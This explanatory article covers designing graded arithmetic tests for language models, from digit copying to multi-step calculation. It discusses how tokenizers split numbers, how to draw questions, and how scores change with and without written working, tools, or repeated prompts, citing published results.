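# Testing language-model arithmetic with a graded series of tasks, from copying to multi-step calculation

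## What a graded arithmetic test is and what it can show

A graded arithmetic test is a set of calculation questions for a language model, arranged in levels. Each level is a kind of task that requires something the previous level did not. The first level is copying a number, followed by addition, multiplication, reciprocals and roots, shifts in powers of ten, unit conversions and calculations that chain several steps. The usual way to make questions harder within a level is to increase the length, the number of digits in an operand (a number the operation is applied to).

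Suppose a model is asked to multiply 47 by 36 and answers 1,682 instead of 1,692. On paper, one multiplies 47 by 6 to get 282, multiplies 47 by 30 to get 1,410, and adds the two. Carrying 3 instead of 4 in 47 × 6 would give 272 instead of 282, and a final answer of 1,682. Writing 1,400 for 47 × 30 would lead to the same answer, as would getting both partial products right but making a mistake in the tens column of the final sum. Some wrong answers are more informative. An answer of 1,786 is 47 × 38, which suggests a misread digit, and 423 is 282 plus 141, which suggests that the model treated the 3 in 36 as three units instead of three tens. But many wrong answers, like 1,682, fit several causes equally well.

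A tester can use easier questions to narrow down why a model gets 47 × 36 wrong. The tester asks the model to copy 47 and 36, multiply 47 by 6, and add 282 and 1,410, then repeats these tasks with other numbers until chance errors have little effect on the results. If the model gets the copies and small products right but the sums wrong, addition is the likely source of the error.

Ordinary mathematics benchmarks rarely allow this. GSM8K, a widely used collection of school word problems, scores only the final answer, and *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that this score combines understanding the language, planning the solution and doing the arithmetic. *Number Cookbook* (2024) argues for starting with the simplest tasks, because if a model cannot reliably pick out a given digit of a long number, there is reason to doubt that it can add, which requires every digit.

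This reasoning assumes that the model does the harder task by way of the easier ones, but the model may work differently. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Zhou and colleagues found that older models such as GPT-J represented numbers as combinations of waves. Some parts of the network estimated the rough size of an answer while others worked out remainders, which is not how people learn to add at school. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of addition, likewise describes current models as neither strictly human-like nor purely compositional, meaning that they do not simply build hard tasks out of easy ones. A model may therefore get full marks on every part and still fail the whole task. A gap in scores between two levels is evidence about where a fault lies, but confirming it requires looking at the wrong answers.

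### How a model reads and writes a number

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, and it produces them one at a time. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end. The model cannot change earlier tokens, but it can write a correction later if the rules of the test allow one.

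Before any of this, a program called a tokenizer cuts the question into tokens, and it need not cut numbers into single digits. Many tokenizers use byte pair encoding. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) explains that this method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. This compresses text well but splits numbers haphazardly. In the paper's illustration, 710 may get its own token while 711 does not, and the tokenizer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cut four-digit numbers in several different ways. Many developers have since adopted one of two regular schemes.

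| Scheme | How 8302080 splits | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Byte pair encoding with no rule for numbers | Depends on which digit strings were common in the text | GPT-3, Claude 2.1 |
| Single digits | 8 · 3 · 0 · 2 · 0 · 8 · 0 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Qwen, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 |
| Groups of three from the left | 830 · 208 · 0 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3, Claude Opus 4.1 |

The older entries come from Singh and Strouse, those for Qwen and the newer Llama models from *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), and the rest from Bie and colleagues. OpenAI publishes its tokenizer, so anyone can look up how it splits a number. The schemes for Claude and Gemini are inferred from token counts. A test-builder can repeat the inference in a few minutes by sending numbers of increasing length to the developer's token-counting service and recording the totals.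 For Claude Opus 4.1, the count rose in step with the number of digits divided by three and rounded up, as it would if the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three. For Gemini 2.5, it rose by one for every digit. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, also inferred three-digit groups from Claude's token counts in September 2026.

Grouping digits from the left can misalign the tokens of a sum with those of its operands. In an example from Singh and Strouse, 8302080 and 3529456 add up to 11831536. The operands split into 830 · 208 · 0 and 352 · 945 · 6, and the answer into 118 · 315 · 36. The middle token holds the thousands, hundreds and tens in both operands, but the ten-thousands, thousands and hundreds in the answer, so the model cannot get the answer's middle token by adding the operands' middle tokens. If the numbers are written with commas, as 8,302,080, 3,529,456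 and 11,831,536, they split at the commas and tokens for the same places line up.

This problem affects more than one sum. *IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator module built into Llama 3.1 8B, notes that the fourth digit from the left always falls in the second token, whereas the token holding the tens or units digit depends on the number's length. For example, the units digit is the last of three digits in its token in a six-digit number but has its own token in a seven-digit number. Arithmetic needs places counted from the right, so a test that varies the length of numbers also varies how the tokens line up with those places, unless its author controls for this. Punctuation can also change the tokens. Loeber, in *Everything we know about LLMs doing Arithmetic*, warns that a model may interpret 483,647 and 483647 differently because their tokens differ.

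Single-digit tokens remove the grouping problem, but the model still writes its answer from left to right, while written addition runs from right to left. One adds the units, passes any carry (the amount that goes to the next column on the left), adds the tens, and so on. For example, 4,527 + 5,472 is 9,999, but 4,527 + 5,473 is 10,000. Raising the last digit of the question by one changes every digit of the answer and makes it longer. To choose the first token correctly, the model must already have worked out the carries from the units column upward. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between the task and the way such models learn, since they are trained to predict the next token, while the digits that decide the carries are at the end of each operand. Reversing the digits, so that the units come first, lets the model write the answer in the order in which the addition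 is done.

### Three conditions

A standard model runs through a fixed stack of layers once to choose each token. If it may write other tokens before the answer, it runs through the layers again for each one and can use what it has already written. The amount it may write is therefore part of the task definition, and a score means little without it.

- **No working.** The model must give the answer at once, without writing intermediate steps. Whatever carries the first digit depends on, the model has to settle them before that digit appears.
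- **Written working.** The model may write intermediate steps before it answers, either visibly or in hidden reasoning that the user does not see. It can then add column by column from the right, put down each carry, and write out the result in the usual order at the end.
- **Tool use.** The model may run code or call a calculator. The machine does the sum, and the model has to call it, pass it the right operands and copy the result back without a slip.

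The division is old for this field. In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022), Qian and colleagues tested GPT-3 on addition in much this way: without steps, with written steps in coarser or finer detail, and with programs it could call. They also set copying and list-reversing tasks, so the paper is an early example of a graded series.

A test of arithmetic without written working can easily allow some by accident. Commercial models come with a reasoning setting, but you can't tell from its name how much the model will write. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) lists the average number of tokens that several models produced per problem. GPT-5 averaged 21 tokens for an addition on its minimal setting and 3,779 on its maximal one; for a multiplication, the averages were 21 and 8,749. Gemini 2.5 Pro still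 averaged about 108 tokens for an addition on its minimal setting, which is enough to include a good deal of arithmetic. Kimi K2, with no reasoning mode switched on, averaged 13 tokens for additions and 78 for multiplications. A product isn't long enough to explain the difference, so the model seems to have sometimes written out steps unasked. Because working and tools usually raise scores, anyone reporting a no-working score has to count or cap the tokens.

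### The starting point: GPT-3 in 2020

Digit-by-digit testing of large language models begins, for most purposes, with GPT-3. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), put plain questions such as the sum of two numbers to the model, with solved examples in the prompt and no working. They scored by exact match, under which an answer counts only if every required digit is right. The largest version of GPT-3 got these shares right:

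| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Four-digit addition | about 25% |
| Five-digit addition | 9 to 10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |

In the addition rows, the numbers get longer but the operation stays the same. The rule for adding a column is the same for five-digit numbers as for two-digit ones, so a model that had learned the rule and applied it reliably would not have lost so much accuracy. Brown and colleagues found that in its wrong answers the model often failed to carry a 1. GPT-3's irregular tokens complicate the comparison, though, because longer numbers were also split less predictably.

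The top and bottom rows use operands of the same length but different operations. GPT-3 could read two-digit operands, since it added them without error, so misreading is a poor explanation for the failed multiplications. The model may instead have got the partial products wrong, or got them right and failed to add them. The second is quite possible because multiplying two-digit numbers on paper can mean adding a three-digit number to a four-digit one, and GPT-3 was already unreliable at additions of that size. Brown and colleagues had no intermediate task, such as multiplying a two-digit number by a single digit, that would have shown which error occurred.

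### Why anyone still tests arithmetic in late 2026

Those scores are now six years old, and models have changed greatly since. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recalls that only a few years ago people mocked the leading models for failing to multiply consistently, and counts the open problems that AI has since helped to solve. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers.

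Arithmetic is still used to test language models because it is convenient. The supply of questions is practically endless. Bolton and colleagues count 8.1 million ways to multiply a three-digit number by a four-digit one, and for two ten-digit numbers the figure is about 8 × 10¹⁹, too many for a model to have seen more than a tiny fraction in training. A few lines of code can compute the correct answers, so marking is not open to dispute. Testers can also make the questions harder by increasing the number of times a simple rule must be applied, which Loeber observes can be done without limit. A famous open problem has none of these advantages. Once it is solved, the solution enters the next model's training data, so the problem cannot be used as a test again.

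Whether a language model calculates exactly matters even though calculators exist, because people ask models for figures and the models do not always use a calculator. Bie and colleagues think that tools or targeted training could probably fix the particular failures they found, but they study arithmetic as "a convenient probe" of weaknesses that may be harder to see elsewhere. Using the test this way requires some caution, because training a model specifically on long addition will improve its score without necessarily fixing the wider weakness.

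The test cannot rank models by their ability in advanced mathematics. People learn arithmetic first, but Bie and colleagues stress that models break this order. A model searching for a proof can write at great length, and a checker such as Lean rejects any step that does not follow. A model multiplying two long numbers without showing its working gets one attempt, and nothing catches a wrong digit. Advanced mathematics and exact calculation should therefore be measured separately. Even if a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would not be evidence that it could multiply 47,306 by 8,219 correctly in one attempt, nor would a wrong product be evidence against the proof.

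## Choosing the levels and drawing the questions

Someone building a graded test has to choose the tasks, put them in order and decide which numbers to use. The series below has six levels. For each level, the third column lists the lower levels that a person working on paper would use.

| Level | New demand | Relies on | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copying and digit lookup | Keep every digit in order and find a given place | Nothing lower | Which digit is fourth from the right in 7305918264? | 8 |
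| 2. Addition | Line up the places and pass on carries | Copying | 48307 + 6958 | 55265 |
| 3. Multiplication | Form the partial products and put each in its place | Copying, addition | 4729 × 386 | 1825394 |
| 4. Division, reciprocals and roots | Estimate each digit, check it and decide where to stop | Copying, subtraction, multiplication | 1 ÷ 47 to six significant digits | 0.0212766 |
| 5. Powers of ten and units | Move the decimal point the right distance in the right direction | Copying, and multiplication for some units | Convert 0.0473 km² to m² | 47300 |
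| 6. Multi-step calculation | Do the steps in order and use each result in the next | Every level that a step uses | (638 + 2745) × 17 ÷ 29 to five significant digits | 1983.1 |

Writing out a method for a level can show what the level relies on. Liu and Low (2023), in *Goat*, did this to train a small model, LLaMA 7B, to multiply and divide. The model worked out 397 × 4429 by copying the expression, splitting 397 into 300 + 90 + 7, multiplying 4429 by each part and adding the products one at a time. It divided by copying, comparing, subtracting and multiplying by a single digit. Liu and Low then trained versions that each left out one step of the written multiplication. Leaving out the split made little difference, but the step-by-step addition was crucial. This suggests that multiplication depends on addition, at least in a model taught this method.

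Some gaps between levels are wide enough to need an intermediate task. *Number Cookbook* includes a form of addition that ignores carries, so that 12345 and 34567 give 46802. If a model passes this task but fails ordinary addition, it can line up digits and add them in pairs, so the fault is probably in carrying. Between addition and multiplication, a tester can ask for a long number times a single digit, which the GPT-3 experiment left out. Subtraction fits in the addition level but needs its own score. When Liu and Low tested GPT-4 in May 2023 without having it write out its working, it got 94.1% of sums of two 16-digit numbers right but 59.6% of differences.

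### Where powers of ten belong

Multiplying by a power of ten is one of the easiest operations in arithmetic. The digits stay the same and the decimal point moves, so 6.083 × 1000 is 6083. This takes no addition and no multiplication table, so a level of these questions could come directly after copying.

It is fifth in the table because it tests the size of a number separately from its digits. A model that converts 0.0473 km² to 4,730 m² has every significant digit right but is wrong by a factor of ten. Harder tasks also require this skill. In an example from *Number Cookbook*, adding 9.92 × 10¹⁶ and 9.731 × 10¹⁸ requires first shifting one of the numbers by two places. GPT-4o and the other leading models in that 2024 test handled short whole-number sums well but averaged below 20% on fractions and scientific notation, even with the shortest numbers.

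Units complicate the placement further. Converting kilometres to metres only moves the decimal point, while converting miles to metres means multiplying by 1,609.344. A tester could reasonably split the level, putting decimal-point shifts after copying and other unit conversions after multiplication. Passing the shift questions does not show that a model can multiply or divide.

### Length and other ways to make a question harder

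A question's difficulty depends on the kind of operation and the length of the numbers. A good design combines each operation with each length, for example by asking for both sums and products of 2-, 4-, 8- and 16-digit numbers, so that a tester can compare operations and lengths separately, as with GPT-3's scores.

Longer numbers add more work to some tasks than to others, though. Adding two numbers of *n* digits takes *n* column sums, while multiplying them on paper takes *n*² products of single digits. Going from four digits to eight raises the number of column sums from 4 to 8 and the number of products from 16 to 64. *Number Cookbook* therefore uses numbers of up to 20 digits for its harder tasks and up to 100 for its easier ones.

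The number of single-digit products does not determine difficulty either. Multiplying a 16-digit number by a single digit takes 16 of them, and multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine. Yet in Liu and Low's test, GPT-4 got 61.5% of the first kind of problem right and 30.3% of the second. Multiplying two three-digit numbers also requires adding three partial products, while multiplying by a single digit does not. Dai and Fan use an even simpler task to study length without changing the kind of work. In their Stable Counting Capacity test, a model counts repeated symbols in longer and longer strings until it fails.

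Within a level and a length, a tester can still vary several things:

- **Carries.** In a sum of two random numbers, about half the columns carry. A 20-digit sum therefore has about ten carries, and only about one in 200,000 has none. Random questions can't separate the effect of carries from that of length, so the tester has to build sums column by column with a chosen number of carries.
- **Non-zero digits.** 857483 × 400 is nominally a six-digit by three-digit multiplication, but it amounts to multiplying by 4 and writing two zeros.
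- **Significant digits.** Asking for 1 ÷ 47 to twelve significant digits instead of three makes the calculation much longer without changing either operand.
- **Number format.** The same quantity can appear as a whole number, a decimal, a fraction or in scientific notation, with or without commas. In 93.81 + 9.976, both operands have four digits, but lining up their last digits gives the wrong answer.

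Changing two of these at once makes a drop in accuracy hard to explain, so each comparison should change only one.

### Two earlier designs

Two published tests show the trade-off between favouring many operations and favouring many lengths. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MATH 401, a set of 401 expressions in 17 groups. Sixteen groups have 25 questions each, and the other contains only Euler's identity. The groups start with sums of numbers up to ten and go on to multiplication, division, powers, long expressions with brackets, trigonometric functions and logarithms.

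The test covers many operations but few number lengths. Whole-number multiplication has only two groups, one with numbers up to 100 and one with numbers up to 100,000. ChatGPT got every question right in the first group and every question wrong in the second, and GPT-4 also got every question in the second group wrong. These results don't show whether accuracy starts to fall at three, four or five digits. In Liu and Low's test two months later, GPT-4 answered without writing out its working and got 99.4% of two-digit products right, 30.3% at three digits, 5.3% at four and none at five.

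*Number Cookbook* puts more weight on length. It takes 17 tasks from the Chinese school curriculum, including arithmetic, comparing numbers, finding digits and converting between formats. Each can in principle use whole numbers, decimals, fractions or scientific notation, and 41 of the resulting 68 combinations are in the test. There are 1,000 questions for each task and length, or slightly fewer where removing duplicates left a gap. The instructions told the models to answer directly, without working or tools. Besides exact match, the paper reports two partial-credit measures. GPT-4o's exact-match scores for addition, averaged over four bands of length, were as follows:

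| Length band | Whole numbers | Decimals |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Second | 80% | 60% |
| Third | about 40% | 15% |
| Longest | 15% | under 5% |

A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that GPT-4o could add. The decline over the other rows is more useful because it indicates how far a user in 2024 could have trusted the model's sums.

Neither test covers all six levels. Each question in *Number Cookbook* has at most two input numbers, so there is no multi-step level. It also leaves out roots and the division of decimals, largely because the answers can have infinitely many digits. Anyone adding those tasks has to state how many significant digits the answer needs. MATH 401 has multi-step expressions, but they use numbers no larger than 100, and the group has only 25 questions, so each answer changes the group's score by four percentage points.

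### Drawing the numbers

The questions should be new, because any fixed list on the web, such as MATH 401, may end up in the training data of later models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, put their questions in a password-protected file to keep automated collectors out. An easier solution for arithmetic is to publish the program that generates the questions but withhold the seed, the starting value that determines its random choices, until the test is over. Others can then reproduce the questions exactly or draw a new set.

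If a program picks whole numbers at random from 1 to 99,999, with every value equally likely, 90% will have five digits, 9% will have four, and fewer than 1% will have three or fewer, so the score almost entirely reflects performance on five-digit numbers. It is better to draw the length first, giving each length the same chance, and then fill in random digits, starting with a non-zero one. Liu and Low instead sampled evenly on a logarithmic scale, which also gives each length about the same chance. As a side effect, about 30% of the numbers start with 1, because the distance from 1 to 2 on such a scale is 30% of the distance from 1 to 10.

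Operations with two operands need a length for each, and accuracy can depend on the combination. In Liu and Low's test, GPT-4 added two 16-digit numbers correctly 94.1% of the time, but only 9.4% of the time when one number had 16 digits and the other had eight. The second task is easier by hand, since half the columns contain only one digit. Liu and Low suspect that tokenization causes the drop, and GPT-4's grouping of digits from the left fits that explanation. The last token of a 16-digit number holds one digit and that of an eight-digit number holds two, so the places do not line up as they do with two 16-digit numbers. Equal and unequal lengths need separate scores, because an average over both would describe neither.

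Tests on one- and two-digit numbers can include every possible question, so the score doesn't depend on which ones are drawn. There are only 100 ordered pairs of single digits to add and 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers to multiply. But a model can memorize a set this small. Liu and Low trained LLaMA on every two-digit product without intermediate steps, and after nearly ten passes through the list it got around 90% of them right. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the model fitted the particular examples without learning a general method. High scores on two-digit products are therefore weak evidence that a model can multiply, and a test also needs longer numbers.

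Random drawing also produces trivial questions, sometimes many of them. If a program draws both numbers in a division from the same range and asks for a whole-number quotient and a remainder, the first number will be smaller than the second in about half the questions. In those questions, such as 423 ÷ 968, the quotient is 0 and the remainder is the first number. A model that cannot divide might therefore score about 50% by always answering 0 and copying the first number as the remainder.

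Comparison questions can also be trivial, because when two numbers differ in length, the longer one is larger. *Number Cookbook* therefore includes a separate hard version, in which both numbers have the same length and share their first digits, as 12949 and 12961 do. It also divides multiplication into an easy version, where the shorter number has at most two digits, and a hard version, where the shorter number has more than half as many digits as the longer one. Labelling trivial cases is better than deleting them, because a model that gets them wrong may have misunderstood the instructions.

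The test should exclude famous numbers, because a model may have memorised them. In Yuan and colleagues' results, OPT, a 2022 model from Meta, answered only 22% of MATH 401 correctly, including a third of the additions and subtractions. Yet it completed Euler's identity, *e*^(iπ) + 1 = 0, which InstructGPT failed to do despite scoring 57% overall. The equation appears in many textbooks and articles, so OPT had very probably learned it as text. Models may also have memorised the first digits of π and √2, the speed of light in metres per second and the powers of two, so a question about √7318 is safer than one about √2. Less famous numbers can also differ in familiarity. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues that linked accuracy in arithmetic to how often the numbers occurred in the training data. Choosing numbers at random largely removes this difference only if the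 numbers are long.

Finally, the wording should stay the same from level to level, or vary in the same way at each. LLaMA 65B scored 28% on MATH 401 when Yuan and colleagues introduced the questions with a typesetting command for equations, and 5% when they used "Calculate:". A change of wording between addition and multiplication could therefore produce a gap in scores unrelated to either operation. Zhou and colleagues put every question to their models in 15 different phrasings, which lets a tester measure this effect.

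### Does difficulty for people predict difficulty for models?

The levels follow the order used in school, so they reflect what people find hard. Zhou and colleagues examined whether the same things are hard for models, using addition and four other kinds of task. They asked people how likely an average person was to fail at various questions. For addition, the number of carries matched those expectations best, so the researchers used it to give each sum a difficulty from 0 to 100. The sum 24427 + 7120 scored 35, and a sum of a 22-digit and a 20-digit number scored 99. They then tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The models had no tools, but the limits on answer length left room for some working.

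Accuracy fell as human difficulty rose, and the correlation was strong in every case except the BLOOM models on addition. So the school order is a sensible first guess. But models also failed easy questions. No model in the LLaMA family reached 60% even at the lowest difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail at "Add 3913 and 92", even though they succeed when the question reads "3913 + 92 =". A tester who skipped the lower levels because a model had passed the higher ones would miss such failures.

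The way Zhou and colleagues selected their sums limits what the addition results can show. To keep pairs of long numbers from dominating the top of the scale, they removed every sum in which the harmonic mean of the two lengths, an average that leans towards the smaller value, was above 50. A 100-digit number could therefore be added only to a number of 33 digits or fewer. This left the longest sums with operands of very unequal length, and GPT-4 did unusually badly on such sums in Liu and Low's test. Some of the decline with difficulty may come from misaligned tokens, a problem people don't have.

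Their models also predate those that reason at length before answering. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later posted dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. These anecdotes show that the problem still occurred in late 2024, but not how common it was.

More recent comparisons of people and models on language tasks also find a partial match. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, on its "max" setting, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa" in a letter puzzle, but the models missed them over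 92% of the time. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that people and models differed on which of two types of misleading sentence was harder. These studies don't measure arithmetic, but they give little reason to assume that newer models have come to share the human order of difficulty.

### When a model passes a higher level and fails a lower one

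Psychologists call a set of questions a Guttman scale if passing any one of them means passing all the easier ones. Louis Guttman described such scales in the 1940s. Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, quotes an arithmetic example in which a pupil who gets a subtraction right should also get an earlier addition right, but may or may not get a later multiplication right. On a perfect scale, the total score shows exactly which levels a model passed. With six levels, only seven of the 64 possible combinations of passes and fails fit the scale, one for each total from zero to six, so a total of four means that the model passed levels one to four.

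Real results rarely fit the pattern perfectly, so researchers count the answers that break it as errors. The coefficient of reproducibility is 1 minus the number of errors divided by the number of responses, and by convention it should be at least 0.90. If ten models each take six levels, there are 60 results, and up to six can be errors. Linacre found in simulations that the coefficient depends heavily on how much the test-takers differ in ability, and concluded that it is of little use for checking data. A tester could reach 0.90 by including some very weak models and some very strong ones. Examining each reversal individually is more informative.

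Many reversals, where a model scores higher on a harder level than on an easier one, come from the questions. ChatGPT scored 80% on division in MATH 401 and 65% on multiplication, but the divisions used numbers up to 100, while a third of the multiplications used numbers up to 100,000, and ChatGPT failed all of those. GPT-4 got 96% of the long expressions right and none of the large multiplications, but the long expressions contained only small numbers, and GPT-4 worked through them all step by step. Neither result would count as a reversal if the levels had been compared with numbers of the same length and under the same condition.

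Yuan and colleagues also relied on an assumption of this kind. They had a limited number of requests to GPT-4, so they gave it only the groups that ChatGPT had failed to answer correctly. In reporting an overall score of 84% for GPT-4, they therefore assumed that it would have passed every group the weaker model passed.

Other reversals do reveal something about the model. *Number Cookbook* found that models did better on the hard version of its comparison task than on the ordinary one. People can easily compare numbers of different lengths by seeing which is longer. The models were poor at judging length, and the paper suggests that they may have had to compare digit by digit, which is simpler when the numbers are already aligned, as they are in the hard version. When Liu and Low asked GPT-4 to show its steps, some of its long multiplications and divisions contained wrong intermediate results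 followed by the right answer. In those cases the final answer can't have depended on the written steps as a person's would.

To find out which kind of reversal has occurred, the tester can build lower-level questions from the operands of higher-level questions the model got right. Suppose a model multiplies 4729 by 386 correctly but scores badly on addition. The tester asks it for 4729 × 6, 4729 × 80 and 4729 × 300, and then for the sum of the three products, under the same condition and in the same format. If it gets these right, the original addition questions were probably harder than the sums inside the multiplication. If it keeps getting the additions wrong over many such problems, it is probably multiplying by another method, and its addition score can't explain its multiplication errors.

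## Deciding what working the model may do

The same question tests a different ability in each of the three conditions. With no working, 4729 × 386 tests whether a model can do the whole calculation internally. With written working, it mainly tests whether the model can follow a method without slips, and with a calculator, it mainly tests whether the model can use the tool correctly.

Testing without working therefore suits research into what a network can compute internally, and allowing written working suits questions about careful execution. A company that plans to have a model prepare invoices should test it with the tools and settings it will have in practice, since neither of the other scores measures how often the finished system will be wrong. Scores with and without working can differ widely. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood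 Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of a set of 907 mostly easy competition problems with no working and 90.6% with 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

Every level should have the same rule on written working, or a gap between two levels may only reflect a difference in the working allowed. Better still, the tester can run the whole series both with and without working. If a model fails multiplication without working but passes with it, it can evidently follow a method and lacks only the capacity to do so in one attempt. If it fails both ways, the tester should look for a faulty step in the written working.

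| Setting | No working | Written working | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Give only the number, at once | Work step by step, then give the answer on a last line | Same as in the finished system |
| Start of the reply | "Answer:", if the service allows it | Left to the model | Left to the model |
| Reasoning setting | Off, or the lowest available | A fixed budget, reported with the score | Same as in the finished system |
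| Length limit | The longest answer plus a few tokens | Well above what the model usually writes | Same as in the finished system |
| Tools | None in the request | None in the request | Calculator or code |
| What to log | Visible and hidden tokens, replies that contain working | Visible and hidden tokens, replies cut off by the limit | Tokens, and the input and output of every call |

### Getting an answer with no working

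Greenblatt's prompt told the models to answer immediately with just the number, in a fixed format, without explanation or reasoning. Ten solved examples preceded the real question, laid out as earlier turns of the conversation in which each reply contained only an answer. Such examples can matter more than the instruction. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B on four-digit multiplication with no working or tools. It scored 0.0% without examples and 90.6% with ten, so the zero did not mean the model was unable to multiply.

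Some services also let the tester write the beginning of the reply, which the model then continues. If the reply already starts with "Answer:", the natural next token is the first part of a number. Claude Opus 4.5 allowed this, but Baherwani and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did not. For such models, Greenblatt put "Answer:" at the end of the question instead, which has a weaker effect. Another method works with open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. These models normally write their reasoning between two markers. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) inserted both markers with nothing between them, so that Kimi K2.5 went straight to its answer.

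A tester who can do none of this has to discourage working and then check the replies for it. Discarding the replies that contain working inflates the score, because models tend to write out working for the harder questions. Suppose a test has 500 easy questions, of which the model can answer 90% without working, and 500 hard ones, of which it can answer 20%. Its true no-working score is 55%. If it writes out working for 200 of the easy questions and 400 of the hard ones, and the tester discards those 600 replies, the remaining 400 contain 290 right answers, a score of 72.5%.

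Baherwani and colleagues saw this happen with multi-step arithmetic. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a row of counting numbers before its answer, 61% of its replies contained reasoning and were discarded, and the rest scored 67.4%. When they wrote the start of the reply themselves, almost no reply contained reasoning and the score was 57.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points from the counting numbers, but about 90% of its replies contained reasoning, so its score of 91.7% is based only on the few that remained, probably for easy problems. Testers should report how many replies they discarded, and readers should put little trust in a no-working score that leaves out more than a few per cent of replies.

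Limiting the length of the output stops a model from writing long working, but the limit has to allow for the tokenizer. A 20-digit answer takes 20 tokens in a model that writes one digit per token and seven in a model that writes up to three. The first model also gets nearly three times as many forward passes while writing the answer, so "no working" is never quite the same condition for both.

A model's score can also vary with where it is hosted. On the same multiplication problems, Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on Baherwani and colleagues' machines and 99.3% through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosts. The cause is unclear, but the difference is larger than many differences between models. Reports of results for an open-weight model should therefore give the host and version as well as the model.

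### The same question in three layouts

Even with the working switched off, the rest of the prompt can change the score by ten points or more. Greenblatt showed this in December 2025 with 3,000 computer-generated expressions. Each has five to seven operations on integers from −99 to 99, as in this one, written in the programming language Python:

(77 - -56) - (-65 - (((-35 * 23) // 30) * -68))

The double slash means division rounded down to a whole number. −35 × 23 is −805, and −805 ÷ 30 is about −26.8, which rounds down to −27. Multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, and subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901. The first bracket is 133, and subtracting −1,901 from it gives the answer, 2,034. A model that rounded towards zero, to −26, would get 1,966. The expressions test a rounding convention as well as arithmetic, so anyone reusing them should score questions with negative divisions separately.

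Greenblatt stated each expression once and then, in other runs, several times in a row. The models still had to answer at once. Claude Opus 4.5 got 46.2% right when it saw the problem once, 55.1% when it saw it twice, 58.5% at three times and 60.4% at ten. Going on to 40 repeats brought no further gain. In a second variation, the problem appeared once, followed by filler, text with no bearing on the answer. The filler was simply the numbers from 1 up to 30, 100, 300 or 1,000. A comparison of more models on a smaller sample of the expressions gave these scores:

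| Model, no working | Problem once | Problem ten times | Problem once, then filler to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 13.5% | 14.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro beats Claude Opus 4.5 by six points with the plain layout but loses by 27 with filler, so a tester who used either layout alone would have reported a clear winner.

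The fall in Gemini 3 Pro's score is hard to explain. Filler raised its score on the competition problems from 46.1% to 53.3%, and Baherwani and colleagues found that filler made of counting numbers helped the smaller Gemini 3 Flash on similar expressions. The filler may have disrupted the answer format. When Baherwani and colleagues used lists of animals or fruits as filler, Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score dropped from 90.6% to nearly zero because the model wrote at length instead of answering briefly. Reading a sample of the wrong replies would show whether a drop like Gemini's came from wrong numbers or broken formatting.

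Repeating the expression helps because a model processes text from left to right, and its work at each token can draw only on what came before. A second copy lets the model process the 77 at the start with the whole expression already available. Filler has a similar effect, because the model runs through its layers for every extra token and can store results there for the answer to draw on. But filler can't replace written working. Each written step goes back into the first layer, so the next step can start from a finished result, and this can go on indefinitely. Filler is fixed in advance and carries no result back, so the number of layers still limits how many steps can follow one another.

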